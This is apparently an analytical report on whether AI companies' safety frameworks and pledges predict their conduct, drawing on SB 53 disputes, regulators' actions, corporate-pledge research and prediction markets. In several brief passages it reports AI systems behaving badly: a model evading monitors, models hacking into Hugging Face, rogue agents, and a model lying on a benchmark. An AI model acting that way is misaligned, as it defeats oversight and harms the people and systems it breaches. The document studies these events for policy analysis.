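The legal framework covers more dangers than the Preparedness Framework but requires less of OpenAI when it finds one. It has no equivalent of the promise to halt development, and it doesn't tie particular safeguards to particular tiers. It does cover manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI probably brought it back because the EU Code names the same four broad categories of danger.

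OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. There is a good argument for keeping voluntary promises separate from legal requirements, because OpenAI would have a reason to stop making ambitious promises if they all became legally binding. But this separation also puts OpenAI's most demanding promise in a document that California may be unable to enforce directly.

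SB 53 bans any false statement a developer makes about managing catastrophic risk, including statements about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. California could therefore fine OpenAI for falsely claiming to have followed the framework, even if it could not fine the company for openly ignoring it.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the allegation covers a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had not published risk tiers for any of them. It did apply its Preparedness Framework to these models, but the Midas Project also pointed out that the framework has no assessment for loss of control.

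The case depends on two passages in the Frontier Governance Framework. In one, OpenAI says it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". In the other, it says it also publishes details of its risk assessments at each launch, in a system card or elsewhere.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and said it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It did not explain in its published replies why the tiers were missing.

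The omission matters more for some dangers than for others. The framework doesn't define any tiers for manipulation, so none could be missing. For hacking, a reader could work out the tier, because OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical and OpenAI's definition of Critical closely matches Tier 3.

The most serious gap is that OpenAI did not say which loss-of-control tier Astra had reached. A model reaches Tier 2 if, among other things, it can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model could sometimes evade monitors when told to, which is relevant to that criterion.

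Whether this broke the law is less clear. OpenAI could argue that the words "where appropriate and practicable" mean it didn't have to assign every tier, and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory". The duty to publish is harder to avoid, since SB 53 requires summaries of any assessments made under the framework. But OpenAI could say that the test results in its system cards are those summaries.

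The Midas Project has shown that outsiders can't easily match OpenAI's reports to its legal framework, but not that OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI revised Astra's system card on three dates in September, and none of the changes it listed added the tiers. California's attorney general does not appear to have acted by early December. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

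OpenAI's voluntary framework was a better guide to how it handled Astra than the legal tiers were, because the company publicly tied some of its extra safeguards to the framework's Critical level. OpenAI may have used the legal tiers internally, but outsiders could not tell.

### Earlier complaints

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity, and the group argued that SB 53 had made OpenAI's safety commitments legally binding (Fortune, 2026). Gallagher wrote in the group's own account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that the rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing unintended goals.

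OpenAI said the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. No regulator appears to have settled the question. Three months later OpenAI published its legal framework, which does not contain the disputed rule.

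Gallagher describes two other cases:

- **Google:** Its framework promises new tests after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said its tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that it had run more. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model.
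- **xAI:** In August 2025 it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

The xAI case is the easiest to judge because anyone can compare 71.9% with 50%. It happened before SB 53 took effect, but a company that saw the resulting criticism would have had good reason to leave numbers out of a legally binding framework.

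### Misleading customers

American consumer law applies to AI companies even where no AI statute does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Brinsa (2026), a consultant, explains in the commentary *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that a statement or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Companies also need evidence for objective claims before they make them. A promise that an AI agent runs in an isolated environment could be tested this way, but a statement that a company cares about safety would be much harder to challenge.

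The FTC can also act against an unfair practice without proving that anyone made a false statement. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that wider benefits don't outweigh.

News broke on 30 September 2026 that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, one day after technology leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC had opened the inquiry that summer and that a spokesperson later confirmed it had subpoenaed both companies.

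According to an unnamed source cited in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), each FTC demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC could use the documents it receives to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time, which outsiders usually can't do.

The investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing and may not lead to a case. In 2023, the FTC had already demanded that OpenAI hand over its advertising and its public statements about the risks of its products, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. No public enforcement case against OpenAI appears to have followed.

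Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, alleging that the company had used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and had disregarded safety warnings (Faegre Drinker (2026)). In August, 15 state attorneys general (2026) wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face breach, accusing OpenAI of testing a model "without reasonable controls or oversight".

Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege in their complaints that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

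No court appears to have ruled on these allegations. They concern harm to ChatGPT's users, so a victory for the states would not show that OpenAI had broken its promises about catastrophic risk. But it could establish how much evidence a company needs before it calls a chatbot safe.

### Statements to investors

Securities law adds another risk when a company sells shares. Under US Rule 10b-5, a company can be liable for materially false or misleading statements connected with the sale of its shares, but investors who sue must show that it meant to deceive them or was reckless. Under the stricter Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company without proving intent if its registration statement, the document it files before offering shares to the public, contains a material falsehood or omission.

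Suppose a company wrote in its registration statement that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, but it had released one without testing it. Investors could have a case if the omission was important enough. Their case would be much weaker if the company had written only that it takes safety seriously, because courts usually treat such general claims as "puffery" that reasonable investors don't rely on.

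Anthropic's filing to go public, on 26 October 2026, describes who controls the company more exactly than its public message about safety does. Anthropic presents its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a safeguard for the public interest. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) reports that the trust elects most of the board, but that its power can be amended. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters.

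Investors risk owning part of Anthropic with almost no say in how it is run. Public shareholders couldn't force Anthropic to drop an expensive safety precaution or to keep one. The founders and the trust therefore matter more than stock market pressure for forecasting Anthropic's conduct.

Warnings in such filings are weaker evidence because companies list many possible dangers, knowing that omitting one could lead to a lawsuit. A cautious company and a reckless one may therefore publish similar lists. Anthropic's leaders already warn publicly about catastrophic risks, so repeating those warnings to investors would add little.

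### Does liability make companies honest or vague?

The best evidence that liability encourages vagueness comes from companies that have written one set of rules to comply with the law and another voluntarily. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher says the compliance framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI made a similar separation five months later. Both companies kept their more detailed commitments in their voluntary documents.

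However, frameworks were vague before these laws took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the median company at 16% to 21% on each of four aspects of risk management. Anthropic also weakened its voluntary policy in 2026, so legal liability can't be the only reason companies promise less, and competition also gives them an incentive to do so.

California's fines are probably too small to have much effect by themselves. Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue expects a 30% chance of breaking a precise promise and a 20% chance of being fined the maximum if it does. The expected fine is $60,000 in California but $36 million in the EU. The EU figure is large enough to justify either taking more care to keep the promise or deleting it.

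Liability can also affect how a company judges its own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said its strict rules created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. A legal duty to follow such rules could add to the pressure, because the company usually decides whether its model is capable enough for the rules to apply.

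The laws have nonetheless produced some useful statements. OpenAI's legal framework covers smaller disasters than its voluntary one, and the company must now publish its reasons for any material change. A specific promise in a legal framework is stronger evidence than the same promise in a blog post, because the company could have left it out and can be fined for breaking it. But these frameworks contain few such promises.

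Gallagher argues that audits won't solve this problem if a company can pass by meeting standards that require almost nothing. She favours standards written by independent experts under government supervision, as in financial accounting. The policy analyst Dean Ball sees SB 53's flexibility as a possible strength, because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to know which precautions are best.

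Ball's concern is a good reason not to write technical details into a statute, but regulators could set minimum requirements and revise them. The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* would require the state to adopt minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028. Illinois's audits also begin that year, but without minimum standards, an auditor could confirm only that a company had followed its own rules.

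## Other ways to predict company behaviour

A company's statement helps a forecaster only if it improves on the forecast they would have made without it. Forecasters have four main alternatives to relying on what companies say:

- Commercial incentives suggest that a company will drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. They pointed towards Meta keeping its best models closed, but not towards Anthropic defying the Pentagon.
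- Competitors' releases help mainly with timing. Anthropic launched Claude only after ChatGPT had come out.
- Legal duties are a good guide to which documents a company will publish, but a poorer one to how careful it will be, because most of these laws let it write its own rules.
- Past conduct was the better guide to companies' positions on AI bills, though it missed OpenAI's later support for state laws.

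It is hard to predict a company's behaviour from its incentives, because forecasters have to guess how much a decision will harm the company. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, one market's estimate of the company's value at its stock market debut fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Anyone who expected Anthropic to give in because refusing would ruin the company probably overestimated the damage.

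### The Business Roundtable statement

Other industries have longer records of promises. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, published a statement committing companies to deliver value to workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Initially, 181 chief executives signed it.

*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) followed 128 of the signatory companies for two years through more than 600 corporate documents. At the end, most of the companies' governance guidelines still put shareholders first. Shareholders had submitted more than 40 proposals about carrying out the statement. Most of the companies that responded said signing required no changes, and none accepted that it did.

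Those documents are better evidence of intentions than of conduct. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, used federal penalties as evidence instead. For 2018 and 2020, they compared 141 signatories with 3,961 other public companies, weighted to resemble the signatories in size, profitability and other respects. Signatories were 21 percentage points more likely to have broken a federal rule in a given year. Since 54% of the yearly records in the weighted sample included a violation, this implies violation rates of roughly 65% for signatories and 44% for similar companies. The signatories did not improve relative to the others after signing.

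Dammann and Lawrence (2024) found more favourable evidence in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*. Signatories were slightly more likely than other companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and they later earned higher environmental and social ratings. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that rating agencies favoured signatories, but argue that such ratings reward disclosure more than good conduct. The Russia result is harder to dismiss, though the effect was small.

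The Roundtable statement, like an AI company's mission to benefit humanity, has no deadline, measure or penalty. It is a poor comparison for a safety framework that names specific tests and safeguards.

### Climate pledges

Emissions targets are a closer match because they have deadlines and companies largely report their own results. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies whose targets expired in 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their target, 88 (8.5%) missed it, and 320 (31%) never disclosed the result.

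The success rate rises to 88% if companies with missing results are left out. The researchers could calculate some of the missing results from the companies' emissions, and by that calculation 63% of those companies missed their target. If the same were true of all 320 companies with missing results, the overall success rate would be about 72%.

Companies faced almost no consequences for missing their targets. News media covered only three of the 88 missed targets, and the researchers found no significant reaction from the stock market or environmental ratings. Yet announcing a target had improved a company's ratings and press coverage. Companies whose targets later disappeared were more likely to have fallen behind in earlier years, so checking progress partway through would have helped a forecaster.

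AI companies face more scrutiny than most of these firms, which should help them keep promises that outsiders can check. But they also stand to lose more by keeping an expensive promise, because they could lose their whole market to a rival, a risk that companies cutting emissions rarely faced. DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* cites a PwC analysis which found that only 16% of more than 4,000 companies scaled back their climate commitments in 2025. By contrast, all four of the large AI developers that had made pause pledges weakened or abandoned them within three years.

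Pledges to reach net zero emissions by about 2050 are more like promises about AI systems that don't exist yet. In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) studied nearly 2,000 large companies, of which 70 had such pledges in 2019 and 1,236 had them in 2024. They compared companies before and after pledging with similar companies that had not pledged. Emissions did not fall sharply or immediately after a pledge, though the estimates were consistent with a gradual decline. Some of the more demanding management practices improved, often starting shortly before the pledge. A pledge can therefore be useful evidence of a change already under way, even if it causes little change itself.

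The wording of a pledge can also help predict a company's behaviour. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to separate precise climate commitments from imprecise ones, which they call cheap talk. They applied it to 14,584 annual reports from large companies between 2010 and 2020. Voluntary disclosure was associated with more cheap talk, and only initiatives that engaged directly with particular companies were associated with less. More cheap talk was also associated with higher emissions. These are correlations, but they support giving less weight to an AI company's vague promises, even when it publishes many of them.

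### Forecasts recorded before the event

*Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (The Nonlinear Library, 29 July 2024), an essay by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, argued that the pressure to make profits was making AI companies' internal safety rules ineffective. Hermle and Leicht predicted that scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher notes. They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety rules that reduced their returns.

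Anthropic dropped its pause pledge 19 months later, so the prediction was right about the most important case. But it included no probability or deadline, so it can't be scored. The policy's text also contained a warning. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, though he concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself.

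Prediction sites offer numbers. On Metaculus, where users forecast events without betting money, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because it had detected dangerous abilities. The question attracted 52 forecasters, and the answer was no for all three companies. Later forecasts had more varied results:

| Date of forecast | Event | Probability | What happened |
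|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | One of the three companies announces a pause of all training above a certain size before 2026 | 5% | No such announcement appears to have come |
| June 2025 | The same | 2.5% | The same |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's 2023 security commitments cause a pause of at least a month | 21% | Anthropic withdrew the pledge without having paused under it |
| February 2025 | OpenAI voluntarily pauses research on AI capabilities before 2027 | 16% | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in 2026 |
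| April 2025 | Anthropic announces that a model is ASL-3 before 2026 | 72% | Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI pauses any AI research or training for safety before 2027 | 10% | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training |

The first two forecasts come from Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) and an earlier copy of that question. The next three come from Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money. Its market *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments ... cause them to pause scaling* had fallen to 11% by October 2025. The forecast about OpenAI appeared beside *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, and it is unclear whether a partial pause would count.

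The question's wording complicates the 72% forecast, which otherwise looks good. *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required an unhedged statement from the company that a system was ASL-3, but Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards without establishing that its model needed them. A forecaster could therefore predict the company's conduct correctly and still get the question wrong.

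The last forecast in the table is the clearest miss. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* recorded a 10% chance on the betting exchange Kalshi on 3 June 2026. A pause in training any model counts under the Kalshi contract, so OpenAI's two-week pause appears to meet its terms. If it does, the forecast's squared error is 0.81. However, traders had put only about $5,000 into the market, and nobody in June knew that OpenAI's models would break into Hugging Face the next month.

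Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. The company disclosed the pause later, about two weeks after saying that its most capable models would not need one. The apparent contrast with OpenAI in August was therefore at least partly a difference in what the two companies had disclosed.

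The second pause is further evidence against the argument, set out by Axios on 30 July, that no company can risk slowing down alone. Two rivals had each disclosed a pause within about five weeks, without a binding agreement. It could be that after the break-ins, a short pause was in each company's interest because it reassured customers, lawmakers and future shareholders. But if incentives can explain both pausing and not pausing, they help predict behaviour only when forecasters say beforehand which incentive they expect to be stronger.

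### When pledges could change a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to work out when promises would change behaviour. Its results come from a mathematical model, not from observing companies.

In the model, pairs of teams race to develop a technology and win a large prize. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves faster. A team that skips them may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over time, teams tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

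Suppose that skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. Two careless teams then reach the prize sooner than two careful ones, but they may lose it in a disaster. Ignoring the smaller gains along the way, they do better on average than two careful teams only if the risk of disaster is below 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But carelessness spreads whenever the risk is below 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%, because a careless team beats a careful rival to the whole prize. Between 33% and 78%, competition therefore leads teams to skip precautions even though they would all do better by taking them.

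Han and colleagues then let teams promise each other to be careful. The promise takes effect only if both agree, and making it has a small cost. There are five strategies:

| Strategy | Offers to promise? | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | Yes | Is careful if the rival also promises, careless otherwise |
| Committed punisher | Yes | The same, but punishes a rival that breaks its promise |
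| Cheat | Yes | Is always careless |
| Independently careful | No | Is always careful |
| Openly careless | No | Is always careless |

Punishment slows the cheat down, but it also slows the team that imposes it unless an outside institution does the punishing. In the middle range of risk, the option to promise usually makes carelessness rarer than punishment alone does. This is partly because committed teams are careful only with rivals that promise too, so a team gains no advantage over them by refusing to promise. Some cheats survive when punishment slows the punisher too much relative to how much it slows the cheat. When the risk is low, openly careless teams take over, which Han and colleagues consider a good outcome because innovation is faster.

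Anthropic's 2023 pledge lacked the features that make promises work in the model, since no rival had to make one in return and nobody could slow Anthropic down for breaking it. A joint pacing agreement with verification and penalties would be much closer to the promises in the model. But the model also assumes that teams can recognise a broken promise, which is difficult when companies train their AI in private. And a disaster in the model destroys only the careless team's gains, whereas a real catastrophe could harm people who had no part in the race, so carelessness that benefits the teams in the model could still be bad for everyone else.

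### Making a forecast

A forecaster can combine these kinds of evidence by starting with a base rate, adjusting it for incentives and law, and only then considering how precise the statement is and how much the company gives up by making it. For example, a forecaster could use this method to estimate whether Anthropic will publish another risk report by the end of February 2027. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. It published its last in August 2026 and does not appear to have published another by early December.

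| Step | Reasoning | Change to the odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | About 61% of companies demonstrably met their dated emissions targets | – | 60% |
| Incentives | A report is far cheaper than a pause, and missing the date would look bad while Anthropic prepares to sell shares | Doubled | 75% |
| Law | California enforces Anthropic's separate legal framework, not this schedule directly | None | 75% |
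| Cost and precision | The promise has a deadline, outsiders can see whether Anthropic meets it, and the company needs nobody else's help | Tripled | 90% |

The base rate already comes from companies that had made dated promises, so the last step adjusts only for how this promise differs from a typical emissions target. The size of each adjustment is a judgement, and another forecaster could reasonably arrive at 80% or 95%. The main danger is that Anthropic changes the schedule, as it did with its safety tests in 2024, so the forecaster should decide now that a report published after February counts as a miss, even if Anthropic has changed the deadline by then.

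The forecaster can make a second estimate without the promise to see how much difference it makes. Anthropic would have some reason to publish a report anyway, but not by any particular month, so a 50% chance might be fair. The promise would then add 40 percentage points. But because this promise is easy to keep, keeping it would be little evidence of whether Anthropic would keep a hard one.
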